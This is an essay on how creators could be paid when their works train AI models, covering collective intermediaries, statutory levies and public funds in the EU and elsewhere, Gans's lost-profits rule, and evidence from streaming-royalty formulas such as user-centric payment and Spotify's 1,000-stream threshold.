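Collecting societies mainly save everyone the trouble of signing thousands of contracts. *Market Design for AI*, an economics paper by Dai, Farboodi and colleagues (2026), gives another reason for collective bargaining, which would hold even if contracts cost nothing to sign. Works resemble each other, so when a crime writer sells novels to an AI company, the company needs other crime writers' books less. Each seller ignores this effect on the others, so the price falls for all of them.

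In the model, one AI company buys works from many creators and uses them to estimate the best answer to a user's question. A creator can raise a work's quality, h, at a cost of ch²/2, where c measures how expensive quality is. The works also share a common error because creators follow the same trends and prejudices. The number β measures how strongly each creator follows them, and it is near zero for an original creator. The company's revenue, K, is the precision of its estimate from all the works together.

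The company offers a price per unit of quality, and each creator chooses h equal to the price divided by c. To obtain quality h, the company must therefore pay ch per unit, or ch² in total. Every unit from an original creator adds 1 to K, so the best result for everyone together is h = 1/c, where the cost of one more unit, ch, equals 1. But the company's payments rise by 2ch for each extra unit, so it stops at h = 1/(2c), and original creators produce half the quality they should.

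The loss is smaller for creators who follow the crowd. Dai and colleagues compare them to reporters covering the same event, where the first report is valuable and later ones add almost nothing. Even in the best case, little effort from these creators would be worthwhile, so low prices do less damage. With a very large number of identical followers, quality reaches 79 percent of the best level, against 50 percent for original creators. Dai and colleagues call this gap the "originality penalty". The term means that the market falls further short of what original work would justify, not that original creators receive a lower price per unit.

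Over time the gap can also hurt the company. As models improve, ordinary creators rely on them more and their works become more alike, which pushes the price down further. If original creators then leave, the model's precision cannot rise above a certain level, however much ordinary material the company buys.

The proposed solution is an intermediary that negotiates for all creators and divides the royalties among them. A price per unit is not enough on its own. Suppose there are two original creators, c is 1, and there are no running costs or other offers. Without an intermediary, each creator supplies quality 0.5. The company earns 1, pays each creator 0.25 and keeps 0.5, and each creator has 0.125 left after costs. The best quality is 1 each, which requires a price of 1 per unit. The company would then earn 2 and pay 2, so it would have no reason to take part, and with any running costs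 it would lose money.

The intermediary therefore combines a fixed sum with the price per unit, which economists call a two-part tariff. If each creator supplies quality of 1, the works are worth 2 in total and cost the creators 1 in total, leaving a gain of 1 to share. If the two sides bargain equally well, the company gets 0.5 and each creator gets 0.25. The intermediary does this by paying each creator 1 for quality and taking back a fixed 0.25. The company does as well as before and the creators do twice as well, because the works are better. With other numbers, the fixed sum can be a subsidy to the creator instead of a charge.

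When works overlap, the intermediary also needs a rule for dividing the creators' part of the gain. Dai and colleagues use a relative of the Shapley value. Their rule models every creator's effort as growing in proportion from zero to its best level, and credits each creator with what their effort adds to the net gain along the way. Original work scores well because it keeps adding value, while similar works crowd each other out. They prove that, as long as there is a gain to share, the scheme brings every creator to the best level of quality, balances the intermediary's budget and leaves nobody worse off than they would be under their alternative.

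The proof assumes that the intermediary knows every creator's cost, how far each one follows the crowd, what each could earn elsewhere and how good each work is. In practice creators would have reasons to exaggerate their costs and originality. Dai and colleagues say that their scheme isn't a definitive policy and that finding out what each work contributes is a central difficulty. They suggest that prices from existing markets could serve as a guide at first. This becomes harder if people start to create works mainly for AI training, since those works would have no other market to take prices from.

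The model also assumes that the intermediary is loyal to its creators, and Dai and colleagues have a regulated body in mind. It therefore supports a good case for selling collectively but is much less help in deciding who should be in charge, since a public agency with the same information could apply the same tariff. The argument for control by members has to come from the cases the model leaves out, where the intermediary knows too little and its managers have interests of their own. Contributors then have a reason to want votes, accounts and the power to dismiss managers, though they can't find out how original someone's work is by voting.

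### Bargaining rights and ownership

A new intermediary in the United States would first run into antitrust law. *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* (2026), an essay from RadicalxChange, which designs new forms of ownership and voting, argues that antitrust rules exist to protect scattered people from concentrated power, but that here they protect a handful of powerful buyers by forbidding scattered sellers to cooperate. The essay proposes a "safe harbor", an explicit exception under which groups of rightsholders could form negotiating bodies and bargain with large developers. If talks failed, both sides would go to binding arbitration, so a developer couldn't simply refuse to negotiate.

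The precedent is the Capper-Volstead Act of 1922, which lets American farmers market their produce together. It is a better precedent than the essay makes explicit, because Congress attached conditions. A farm cooperative must either give each member one vote, however much stock the member holds, or limit its dividends to 8 percent a year. Congress could likewise exempt a data intermediary from antitrust law only if small contributors had a real vote. Dai and colleagues agree that a body like the one they propose would probably need a statutory exemption, like those that already exist for several American music licences.

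The proposal has some political support. According to RadicalxChange, the Trump administration's legislative framework for AI urges Congress to let rightsholders negotiate together. But this support may not lead to a law, since a similar bill for news publishers repeatedly passed a Senate committee and never reached a full Senate vote.

RadicalxChange would also give contributors shares in the model in proportion to what they supplied. The idea comes from a 2021 internal memo at Anthropic, made public through the Bartz case, which proposed treating a trained model as a kind of company in which the people behind the data hold equity. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, commented in the margins that the industry might end up with such an arrangement anyway, but only after much hatred and acrimony. No AI company has built it because, according to the essay, a company can't afford to hand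 out ownership while its competitors train on the same material for free.

Equity would let contributors gain from a model's later success, which a flat fee does not. It would also expose them to failure, and creators who dislike volatile income, like those in Zhang and colleagues' model of music fees, might prefer cash. Dividing shares in proportion to contribution also requires a way to measure contribution. RadicalxChange answers that rough estimates for kinds of contributors would be enough, but these depend on data from the training process. Even if the estimates work, somebody must still divide each group's shares among its members, and arbitration with the developer would not settle how to do so. The essay focuses mostly on the size of the payment and leaves the allocation rule largely to the new bodies.

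New organisations run by contributors would begin with no members and nothing to sell. A developer has little reason to deal with a group that represents 2 percent of photographers, and photographers have little reason to join until the group has a deal. Existing collecting societies have an advantage because they already hold mandates, databases and bank details. But their mandates don't cover people who write forum posts or product reviews, and for those people a new organisation may be the only option.

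The overlap between works also makes recruitment harder. Computer scientist Nick Vincent, who wants collectives to be the main bargaining unit for data, notes that when one group shares its data openly, another may lose bargaining power. Similarly, if half the crime writers join an intermediary and the other half sell separately, the company can buy from the second half and offer the first very little. Writers who sell alone also benefit from whatever the intermediary does to hold prices up. Dai and colleagues leave open whether creators would join out of self-interest or would have to be required to by law. Compulsory membership would remove the protection of being able to leave, so a contributor who lost the vote on the formula would have to accept the result.

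## The case for a rule set by law and paid through a public fund

Collecting societies can't make a developer negotiate, and a new intermediary may need a law before anyone has a reason to join it. Supporters of a statutory rule would go further and have the legislature set the main terms: which companies pay, on what revenue, who can claim, and the broad percentages for dividing the money. They would usually do this through a levy, a charge on a product that relies on other people's works. Many European countries already charge one on phones and blank storage media to compensate for private copying, and France requires its collecting societies to spend a quarter of the proceeds on cultural support such as new productions and festivals.

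The argument is that contracts can cover few of the works used in training. A developer that trains on billions of web pages can't find all the owners, and negotiating a price for a typical page would cost more than the page is worth. Open Future argues that even a licensing market that worked well could not cover most of these works. Wolters Kluwer's *GPT-NL respects copyright* discusses a Dutch language model whose developers use nothing without a licence. GPT-NL's arrangement shares out money much as a levy would, but a contract can't compel the large commercial developers, who earn most of the revenue, to join.

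Owners who sue must also prove that the developer used their work. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Bundesregierung will Vergütung für KI-Output*, they can usually do this only when the work is recognisable in the model's output. Like Company, a Hungarian firm, had this problem in its case against Google. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advised the EU's Court of Justice on 3 November that nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained its Gemini models on the firm's articles. The opinion considers training anyway, and finds that the EU exception for text and data mining can cover it without unreasonable harm to owners. If the Court follows this advice, which isn't binding, owners who haven't opted out will have no claim for training under present EU law, and only new legislation could give them one.

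Some economic research supports legislating. A European Parliament study (2025) compares several legal regimes, mainly by their effect on consumer welfare. A compulsory licence with a royalty set by a regulator performs best under most of the assumptions tested. Relying on licensing markets alone risks high transaction costs and too little training data, while free use risks too little new work. These results come from a model and depend on a regulator that can find a reasonable rate.

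### Open Future's mechanism

Open Future published the most developed European proposal on 10 November 2026. It would require a company to pay once it commercially supplies access on the EU market to an AI model trained on publicly available content. The duty applies wherever the company is based or trained the model, so a developer couldn't avoid payment by training in the United States. Research is exempt, and so is releasing a model under an open-source licence, until someone supplies that model commercially.

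The company pays a percentage of its EU revenue from model access into a single European fund. In return, it no longer has to respect individual opt-outs when it trains on publicly available content. Owners keep control of material behind a paywall or other access barrier and can still license it separately. The mechanism does not cover documents a model uses when it answers a question, so news agencies could still sell fresh reporting under contract.

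The law would give creators a claim to payment that they can't waive. A songwriter who signed a contract giving up the claim would still have it, which matters because publishers and labels often have more bargaining power. Collecting societies would have to manage the claims, so no one could demand a separate payment from the developer. This would spare the developer from dealing with millions of claimants, but every creator would depend on a society, including those who never chose to join one.

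Most of the fund goes to creators and rightsholders through these societies, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers. A fixed share goes to organisations that look after publicly available content, such as libraries, archives, museums, open knowledge projects and public service media. EU law has a precedent for this kind of shared payment. When a radio station plays a record, it makes a single payment to performers and producers, and if they can't agree on how to share it, the member state may set the terms.

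Suppose companies earn €10 billion from model access in the EU and the rate is 1 percent. The fund receives €100 million. If libraries and other stewards get 20 percent, €80 million remains for creators and rightsholders. If authors and performers are guaranteed half of that, they get €40 million, an average of €40 each if a million of them claim. These percentages are illustrative, since Open Future does not set the size of the shares, but the choice matters. Raising the stewards' share to 30 percent would leave €10 million less for creators and rightsholders.

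The law would then fix only part of the allocation rule. Somebody must still divide the €80 million among music, text, images and film, and each society must divide its portion among individual works, so members' votes would remain important. People who write forum posts could easily end up with nothing because no society represents them, even though developers train on their posts.

Open Future also leaves two questions about the base unsettled. One is where to draw the line for open models. The other is what unit of use to count when the law deems a company to have supplied model access, presumably because it builds a model into its own products and does not sell access separately. The second could matter a great deal for a company like Google, which can put a model into its search engine and earn money from advertising.

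Open Future consulted two AI developers, the French company Mistral and the German image-model company Black Forest Labs, and takes sole responsibility for the result. Their involvement suggests that some developers could accept such a scheme, but it also means that companies that would pay the levy had early input into its design.

### Other public routes in late 2026

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had already proposed a levy in March on every commercial provider of AI models in Europe, including foreign ones. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Mistral's CEO Proposes a European Revenue Levy on AI to Compensate Creators* cites a report by the news agency AFP that put the rate at 1 to 1.5 percent of revenue. According to ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy*, the proposal would put the money into a central fund for new content and Europe's cultural sectors, and would shield developers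 from liability for training on material accessible online.

Mistral's fund and Open Future's would treat an individual creator differently. A novelist with a statutory claim is owed money because developers may have trained on the novel, and could take a dispute to court, whereas a novelist who wants support from a fund for new content has to apply and may be turned down. Creative Commons, the organisation behind the open licences, also prefers a fund without individual claims. Its *Key Issues* (2026), a position summary for the European Commission, proposes a levy to support the open information ecosystem but no remuneration right.

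The German government would base the payment on what a model produces. dpa-AFX's *Bundesregierung will KI-Anbieter zur Kasse bitten* (2026) reported the plan on 27 November, before the government had published its paper. Providers would pay when their systems generate content in the EU that competes with human work, even if no particular source is recognisable in it. According to Cornelißen, justice minister Stefanie Hubig reasons that EU law governs generation in the EU wherever the training took place. The approach also comes closer to addressing the harm that many publishers complain of. Fagan (2026) cites reporting that HuffPost, Business Insider and The Washington Post lost half or more of their visits from search engines over three years, as AI summaries began to replace search results.

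Under the German plan described in *EU AI Tax Targets Publisher-Competing AI Output* (Mills, 2026), rightsholders who permit unrestricted training would be paid through collecting societies, and those who opt out would negotiate their own licences. The government has not yet decided how to calculate the fee or what counts as direct competition.

None of these European ideas is law. In March 2026 the European Parliament passed a resolution that calls the present rules inadequate for generative AI and, according to Encompass' *Copyright Is becoming industrial policy*, seeks an additional licensing framework. The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026) reports that the Commission opened a consultation on 29 September, with answers due by 3 November. Germany then led other governments in calling for legislation. Euronews' *Germany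 and 10 other EU countries urge new copyright rules* (2026) counted eleven countries on 17 November, Hesse (2026), in *KI und Urheberrecht*, counted fifteen on 20 November, and Satellifacts' *UE / Droit d'auteur* (2026) counted thirteen on 3 December, when they were still asking the Commission for a proposal.

In December 2025, India's trade and industry department released a non-binding working paper that proposes a mandatory licence for AI training. Developers would pay royalties linked to their revenue to a central body. Bot Populi's *Who pays for the commons* welcomes the link to revenue but objects that the plan stays tied to copyright, whereas a broader scheme would also have to decide whether Wikipedia, open access publishers and public media count as contributors.

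Australia has several proposals but no scheme. A Senate committee on AI recommended in November 2024 that the government urgently consult creative industries on a way to pay creators for commercial AI output based on their works. A year later, the government ruled out a text and data mining exception. In June 2026 the head of Good Ancestors, an Australian policy group, wrote in The Strategist's *Compensating creators while unlocking AI training in Australia* (2026) that AI companies and rightsholders were not on track to agree, and proposed a training permit with a separate fund for creators. In October UNSW's *Copyright Plus proposes a fairer deal for creators* (2026) presented another framework.

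### Payment by what a model is for

Most of these plans charge one rate on all model revenue, although a song generator owes more to musicians than a coding assistant does. One way to reflect this difference would be to measure each work's influence. Farchy and Blain propose the easier method of presuming, from the finished system's purpose, how heavily its developer relies on cultural works.

On their three-level scale, a general-purpose chatbot would pay the basic rate and a tool that catalogues a film archive would pay the intermediate rate. A song generator would pay the high rate because its output competes with human works. If the rates were 1, 3 and 8 percent, a song generator with €100 million in revenue would owe €8 million, the same as a general-purpose chatbot with €800 million in revenue.

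Anyone can see what a product does, so rates based on its use can be applied without the developer's training records. They also prevent the developer from buying data cheaply for one stage of training and using it in another. Farchy and Blain add that copyright licences already often vary with intended use. They would have rightsholders propose the rates and renegotiate annual licences with developers, for example through a voluntary marketplace, rather than put the rates into law. A legislature could use the same scale for a levy, which would make every developer pay but lose the yearly renegotiation.

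The boundaries would cause trouble, because a general chatbot can also write songs and novels. If its developer pays the basic rate on all revenue, it pays an eighth as much per euro as a specialised competitor for producing the same song. If the rate depends on the type of output, someone has to classify the chatbot's answers, and only the developer has the records. The German test of direct competition would face the same difficulty. The scale also doesn't divide money among individual works. It could help divide money between sectors, by sending revenue from song generators to musicians, but not when the revenue comes from general-purpose models.

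### Payment for proven losses

In "Permission to Learn", an essay of 28 October 2026, economist Joshua Gans of the University of Toronto proposes a legal rule without a levy or a fund. Under his proposal, developers could train on any content without asking. Creators whose losses pass a threshold could then sue for lost profits, the difference between their actual profits and those they would have made without the AI, so courts would in effect decide who is paid, one claim at a time. Creators could not stop the training, and they would lose the right to statutory damages (fixed sums that American courts can award without proof of loss) for training copies.

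The underlying model comes from *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Gans 2024), published in the *Journal of Law and Economics* in 2026. It assumes there are too many works for developers to negotiate over. A creator sells a work of quality x to customers who value it at anywhere between 0 and x. The most profitable price is x/2, at which half of the customers buy and the profit is x/4. If an AI product gives each customer a chance ρ of getting an imitation without paying the creator, customers will pay only (1 − ρ) times as much as before, and the profit falls by ρx/4 to (1 − ρ)x/4. With x at 400 and ρ at 0.3, the profit drops from 100 to 70, and the creator's claim is worth 30.

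Creators choose quality before they know how much harm the AI will do. Under Gans's example cost function, x²/2, a creator who expects to lose 20 percent of sales revenue on average will cut quality by 20 percent. Full compensation removes the reason for this cut and still lets the developer train on everything. Gans shows that the scheme can therefore produce higher expected welfare than either full copyright or no copyright, provided the compensation doesn't bankrupt the developer.

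Gans's proposal neatly avoids a problem with levies, which pay people who may have lost nothing. It would concentrate the money on those whom AI has actually harmed, and would give developers a reason to stop their models from imitating particular works. But it compensates for lost sales, not for contribution. Someone whose textbook greatly improved a model would receive nothing if the book's sales held up. The welfare benchmark in Gans's own model counts the value of good works to AI training, but compensation for lost profits doesn't reward creators for that value.

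The main practical objection is the cost of proof. In the model, everyone learns each creator's loss after the AI launches. Brinsa (2026), in *Involuntary Credit*, a critique of the essay, points out that a real novelist with falling income would have to pay experts out of that reduced income to show that AI caused the fall. If a claim costs $25,000 to bring and has a 60 percent chance of success, it is worth bringing only if the loss exceeds about $41,700, whatever threshold the law sets. Gans accepts that claims are costly and that smaller creators "may struggle to obtain what they are owed". This is a serious concession, because creators will keep investing in quality only if they expect payment, and developers will prevent imitation only if they expect claims.

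Creators could share the cost of experts in a class action, but lost profits differ from one author to the next. The book settlement paid the same amount for every title, and statutory damages made a uniform payment easier to reach because nobody had to prove how many sales each book had lost.

Brinsa also worries about timing. American courts could rule that training is fair use, while the right to compensation would need an act of Congress, so creators could lose the power to object years before they gain a claim to payment, if they ever gain one. Gans has filed a brief in the copyright litigation against OpenAI that offers the mechanism as a way to assess market harm. In September, the US Department of Justice asked the court to treat training as fair use.

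### What a statutory rule gives up

A levy on revenue doesn't depend on how much of contributors' work a developer uses. A developer would owe the same amount on the same revenue whether it trained on a thousand novels or a million, and a novelist would receive no more for a book on which models rely heavily. The original creators in Dai and colleagues' model would get no extra reward for being original. How much this matters depends on whether anyone can measure influence accurately. If nobody can, a crude formula may be better than a precise one that people can't check.

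The percentages would also come out of political bargaining. Mistral suggested a levy of at most 1.5 percent of revenue, which it would itself pay, while the German music society GEMA asks for 30 percent of net income from music generation. The bases differ, but the gap suggests how far apart the two sides would start. Creators would then have to bargain with libraries and public broadcasters over the stewards' share, and with one another over the split between sectors. Large publishers and societies have lobbyists for this, which most illustrators lack. But the result, unlike a private contract, would be public, and voters could at least find out who had agreed to it.

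Once a percentage is in a statute, it is hard to change. Farchy and Blain criticise mandatory transfers for responding poorly to market developments, and the EU's record supports this. The text and data mining exception dates from 2019, before chatbots were in wide use, and the Court of Justice was still being asked in late 2026 how it applies to them. By contrast, Deezer and Universal took six months to write a new streaming rule. Lawmakers could put the duty to pay in the statute and let a regulator set the rate, as the European Parliament's study assumes. The lobbying would then move to the regulator, which would also need revenue figures that only the developers have. *Creative Sovereignty as National Security* (2026), an academic proposal for the United Kingdom, addresses the need for figures by making auditable transparency a condition of access to the British market.

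Many creators object most to losing the right to refuse. European Business Magazine's *Mistral Wants to Pay Europe for Its Content* reports that critics call Mistral's levy a "get out of jail free card" and that publishers and musicians could no longer refuse or set their own price. Open Future answers that owners can put their work behind a barrier. That suits a newspaper with subscribers, but an illustrator who shows a portfolio openly to attract clients would have to choose between displaying the work and keeping it out of the training data.

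Legislators could keep an opt-out, as Germany proposes, or reject a levy and create a new exclusive right to license works for AI training. *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* argues for the second option. Both would bring back some of the problem that the levy was meant to solve, because owners of sought-after catalogues would make their own deals and developers would again have to find out whose permission they need. The right to refuse is worth most to a company like Universal, which developers will pay for permission, and much less to a photographer whose pictures they have already used and whom nobody would have offered a contract.

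## How much the choice of formula changes who is paid: evidence from streaming

Who chooses the formula matters because the choice can substantially change what some contributors are paid. If streaming services switched between the two main formulas, most small artists would gain or lose only a few euros a year, but royalties for rap would fall by about a fifth on one French service. A single eligibility rule has also left most tracks on Spotify without any claim to recording royalties.

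### Switching to user-centric payment

Before the French study of 2021, four organisations had estimated what would happen if services moved from pro rata to user-centric payment, and they disagreed. Deezer concluded that money would shift from higher-ranked artists to lower-ranked ones, niche genres and domestic acts. Spotify expected older recordings and international artists to gain at the expense of independent labels and French artists. Merlin, which negotiates licences for independent labels, found that the major labels' catalogues would benefit most. Sacem, which studied songwriting royalties, found that the top-ranked tracks would gain. CNM attributes much of the disagreement to differences in data and definitions, and warns that both sides use such studies as marketing arguments.

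CNM therefore designed a common method. Deezer applied it to all its paying subscribers in France in 2019, and the consulting firm Deloitte recalculated a sample of the results. Heavy users made up 31 percent of subscribers, but their plays accounted for 69 percent of the royalties under pro rata. Under user-centric payment, they would account for 31 percent. The tenth of users who played the least would direct over 3,000 percent more money than under pro rata, and the tenth who played the most would direct 72 percent less.

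Money would therefore move from the music that heavy listeners play to the music that light listeners play. Rap would lose 21 percent of its royalties and hip-hop 19 percent. Pop would gain 12 percent, rock 13 percent, hard rock 22 percent and classical 24 percent, although classical starts from a small share. CNM suggests that heavy listeners explain the pattern, but adds that rap, pop and rock are also among the most popular genres with light listeners.

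The effect on individual artists depends on their rank:

| Artists by number of streams | Share of royalties, pro rata | Share of royalties, user-centric |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 9.3% | 7.7% |
| 11 to 100 | 21.6% | 21.8% |
| 101 to 1,000 | 36.4% | 37.2% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 25.0% | 25.1% |
| Beyond 10,000 | 7.7% | 8.1% |

Under user-centric payment, the top ten artists would lose 17.2 percent of their royalties, a loss that CNM puts at several hundred thousand euros a year each on average. Artists beyond rank 10,000 would gain 5.2 percent, which is less than €10 a year each before any label or distributor takes its share. Out of every €1 million in royalties, the top ten would lose about €16,000, of which all the artists beyond rank 10,000 together would receive about €4,000. These figures give little support to the argument that user-centric payment would let small musicians earn a living.

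Some results might surprise supporters of the switch. The five largest distributors would increase their share from 87.8 to 88.5 percent, because recordings more than 18 months old would gain and these companies hold most of them. Spotify's own analysis, also reported by CNM, shows a larger increase for the top four distributors, from 64.1 to 66.9 percent. On Deezer, recordings produced in France would lose 1.8 percent of their royalties. The likely reason is rap, since French recordings account for more than 70 percent of rap and hip-hop streams but less than 30 percent in classical music, jazz and blues. The French culture ministry, which commissioned the study, wants to promote both musical and linguistic diversity, but this formula would help niche genres while sending slightly less money to French recordings.

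Averages also understate the losses of the worst-hit companies. CNM expects a switch to hit some specialised companies extremely hard and says they would need support. A label that releases only rap could lose a fifth of its income from the service even if just as many people played its music.

Moreau, Wikström and colleagues (2024), in *Alternative payment models in the music streaming market*, later reached similar conclusions from 890 million streams by 154,505 users of a leading French platform. They estimated the effect of each of six song characteristics separately, which matters because a song can be rap, new and a hit at once. They found that superstars, new releases, and rap and hip-hop songs would lose under user-centric payment. Both studies use French listening data, so they can't show that rap would lose in a country where its fans listen less. The more general result, that user-centric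 payment shifts money from artists whose fans listen a lot to artists whose fans listen little, follows from the formulas themselves and would hold anywhere.

### Rules that favour particular artists or plays

Moreau and colleagues also simulated artist-centric payment, the type of rule that Deezer and Universal introduced to reward professional artists. They found that it doesn't significantly improve professional artists' pay, and that user-centric payment would redistribute more money.

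Deezer's figure that 97 percent of uploaders get only 2 percent of streams suggests why professional artists gain little from a formula that favors them. Suppose professionals get all the other streams, and those streams count double. Out of every 100 streams, the professionals' 98 then count as 196, while the other uploaders' 2 still count as 2. The professionals' share of the pool rises from 98 to about 99 percent, a gain of about 1 percent, while everyone else's share falls by about half. This calculation treats all professionals alike and leaves out the extra weight for songs that listeners actively engage with. But it shows why it is difficult for any rule to help successful artists by taking money from the least popular ones, who receive very little.

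Jensen and Wikström (2025), in *Expectation Meets Reality*, tested five alternatives to pro rata on data from 160,000 users of a leading French platform. Some gave more money to artists with loyal fans, and others had effects that contradicted their stated purpose. Rules with a clear principle of distribution generally came closer to their stated goals than rules designed to shift money to a particular group of artists. They also found that the changes two platforms had already made moved very little revenue.

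This is a useful warning for anyone who writes a rule for AI, though the difference may come partly from the goals. User-centric payment meets its goal by definition, because it aims to send each subscriber's fee to the artists that subscriber played. A rule that aims to raise professional musicians' incomes can fail, because the result depends on who listens to what. In earlier work, Jensen proposed judging a payment rule by its objectives, its financial impact, whether decision-makers could accept it, and how complex it is to administer.

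The weight given to individual plays can matter more than the weight given to artists. Gierens (2026), in *Weighted Pro-Rata*, argues that services are wrong to pay the same rate for active streams, which the listener chooses, and "programmed" streams, which an editor or algorithm chooses for a playlist. Programmed streams now make up 40 percent of Spotify's total. When a service promotes some artists in its playlists, it reduces the payments to all the others. Gierens proposes giving active streams a higher weight, which could raise their pay rate by up to 67 percent.

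How much of that gain artists would see depends on the weight given to active streams. If active streams are 60 percent of the total and each counts w times as much as a programmed one, the pay rate for active streams is multiplied by w / (0.6w + 0.4). A double weight raises that rate by 25 percent and cuts the rate for programmed streams by 37.5 percent. The increase approaches the full 67 percent only as the weight becomes very large and the service pays almost nothing for programmed streams.

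The result also depends on who classifies the plays. In CNM's interviews, platforms estimated that recommendations account for 10 to 20 percent of streams, while some labels estimated 80 percent. With active streams weighted double, they would earn about 5 percent more if the recommended share is 10 percent, and two-thirds more if it is 80 percent. A service that defines what counts as an active stream therefore controls a large part of the outcome, even if everyone has agreed on the weight.

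### Spotify's threshold of 1,000 streams

In late 2023 Spotify announced that a track would earn recording royalties only if it had at least 1,000 streams in the previous 12 months. Spotify set this threshold itself. Its *Why don’t songs with fewer than 1,000 annual streams earn recording royalties* (2024) explains that the rule does not change the size of the royalty pool or earn Spotify any extra money. Tracks below the threshold had accounted for about 0.5 percent of streams and earned $0.02 a month on average. Distributors commonly require a balance of $2 to $50 before an artist can withdraw money, and banks charge $1 to $20 per withdrawal, so Spotify argues that such small payments often never reached anyone.

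In *Spotify Responds*, Tony van Veen estimated that the rule cost artists $46.9 million in 2024. He runs Disc Makers, which presses CDs and records for independent musicians, so he has an interest in persuading them not to rely on streaming. He started from industry data showing that 175.5 million of 202.2 million tracks, or 87 percent, had fewer than 1,000 streams. He assumed an average of 2 streams for tracks with up to 10 streams, 40 for those with 11 to 100, and 350 for those with 101 to 999. This gives 14.2 billion unpaid streams, which he multiplied by a third of a cent.

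The two sides agree on roughly how much money is involved. Half a percent of a pool of more than $10 billion is about $50 million, close to van Veen's total, which works out at 2.2 cents a month for each track. Spotify puts the number of affected tracks in the tens of millions, fewer than van Veen counts, but more than half of his had 10 streams or fewer and would have earned practically nothing under any rule. The two sides disagree about whether a very small payment is worth making.

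The transaction-cost argument is good for a person with one track that earns two cents a month, but weaker for someone with many tracks, because withdrawal minimums apply to an artist's whole balance. At van Veen's rate, an artist with 20 tracks that each get 900 streams a year would have earned about $59, more than the highest minimum Spotify mentions, and now earns nothing. An artist with one track that gets all 18,000 streams receives the full amount. The rule moves the money withheld from artists below the threshold to those above it, where an artist who used to earn $10,000 a year gets about $50 more, an increase of half a percent.

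When Spotify's plan became public, researchers at CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, discussed it in *Rethinking Royalties*. Joost Poort of the University of Amsterdam thought it unfair to deprive small artists of the money but fair to weigh tiny payments against the cost of making them, which comes out of what rightsholders receive. Ula Furgal pointed out that EU law requires appropriate and proportionate remuneration for authors and performers, and that zero is hardly acceptable. Competition law might also apply, because a dominant company must not discriminate between its suppliers, but Konstantinos Stylianou doubted that Spotify is dominant if it competes with radio and YouTube.

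Several of the researchers objected more to Spotify's power to set the threshold than to the level it chose. Amy Thomas called the threshold arbitrary, and Arthur Ehlinger asked what would stop a private company from later raising it to 10,000 or 100,000 streams. Because popularity is so unequal, each increase would exclude many claimants but redistribute little money. The artists who gained would hardly notice, and those who lost would have little money to fight it.

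### What each formula treats as equal

Economists have tried to settle the argument by listing conditions that a fair rule should meet and working out which rules meet them. Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero (2023), in *Revenue sharing at music streaming platforms*, consider rules that give each artist a score and divide the pool in proportion to the scores. They begin with two conditions:

- **Additivity:** if a service calculates scores separately for different groups of subscribers, such as those in different countries, the scores must add up to the result for everyone together.
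- **Homogeneity:** if every subscriber plays one artist three times as often as another, the first artist's score must be three times as high.

Additivity means that the service can calculate scores one subscriber at a time. Homogeneity then means that each subscriber's contribution to an artist's score must be proportional to how often that subscriber played the artist. Rules that meet both conditions therefore all score an artist by adding up w × t over all subscribers, where t is the number of times a subscriber played the artist, and they differ only in w, the value of one of that subscriber's plays.

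One more condition determines w. If two subscribers who play an artist equally often must have the same effect on that artist's score, w has to be the same for everyone, and the result is pro rata payment. If instead all subscribers must have the same total influence, since they all pay the same fee, w has to be 1 divided by the subscriber's total number of plays, and the result is user-centric payment.

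No rule can do both. Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero (2025) prove in *New methods to compensate artists in music streaming platforms* that this is still true if homogeneity is replaced with the much weaker condition that an artist nobody plays scores zero.

A service can still compromise by letting influence grow with listening up to some limit, so that heavy listeners count for more than light ones but can't dominate the pool. Deezer's artist-centric rule includes such a limit, at 1,000 streams per user. Somebody also has to choose where to set the limit.

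Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero prefer user-centric payment for other reasons. They think that if a group of subscribers plays only certain artists, those artists should together receive at least what the subscribers paid. In the example of two subscribers who each pay 7, the second plays only artist Y, but pro rata gives Y 1.40. Y would earn more by leaving the service with that subscriber. User-centric payment always meets this condition. It also limits how much any single account can change an artist's income, which makes fake accounts unprofitable in the model in *On click-fraud under pro-rata revenue sharing rule* (2026).

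A third way to treat subscribers equally is to split each fee evenly among all the artists the subscriber played, however often. Suppose three subscribers each pay 1. The first plays artist A 100 times, the second plays artist B 10 times, and the third plays A 10 times and B 20 times. Pro rata gives A 2.36 and B 0.64, user-centric payment gives A 1.33 and B 1.67, and the even split gives each artist 1.50. Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero show that the even split is a form of the Shapley value. Under the even split, A's departure would also change B's score by as much as B's departure would change A's, which does not hold under user-centric payment.

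Under the same framework, Spotify's threshold fails additivity. A track with 600 streams in each of two countries earns royalties if Spotify counts the countries together, but would earn nothing if it counted them separately. Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero suggest applying a threshold to each listener instead, counting plays only from people who played the artist a minimum number of times. This would protect artists with a few devoted fans but exclude artists whose listeners each play them only a few times. With a minimum of ten, an artist with 800 plays from two fans would be paid, and an artist with one play from each of 800 people would get nothing.

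### When artists can leave

The simulations apply a new formula to old listening data and assume that behavior would have stayed the same, which is why Moreau and colleagues call their approach "comparative static." But a new formula could change behavior. Under user-centric payment, a light listener's plays are worth the most per stream, so a service wanting to cut its royalty costs could steer light listeners toward cheap recordings. Some people in the industry told CNM that they feared this, while platforms replied that they would have little interest in doing it. Artists and labels could also change what they release and how they promote it.

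Alaei, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022), in *Revenue-Sharing Allocation Strategies for Two-Sided Media Platforms*, study how artists may respond to a payment formula by leaving the service. According to Fuqua School of Business' *How Should Music Streaming Services Pay Artists?*, the team expected to prove that pro rata is bad for small artists. Pro rata does hurt niche musicians and benefit superstars when the set of artists is fixed. But when artists can leave and sell directly to their fans, pro rata can be better for both the service and niche artists.

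An example based on their model shows how this happens. A service has 100 subscribers and two artists. Sixty subscribers are fans of a star and forty are fans of a niche artist. Each spends 85 percent of their listening on their favourite and 15 percent on the other. The star's fans listen 15 percent more, so the service is worth 11.50 a month to each of them and 10 to each of the niche artist's fans. It charges 10, everyone subscribes, and it collects 1,000. The star could leave and charge each of the sixty fans 85 percent of 11.50, earning 586.50 in total. The niche artist could earn 340 alone.

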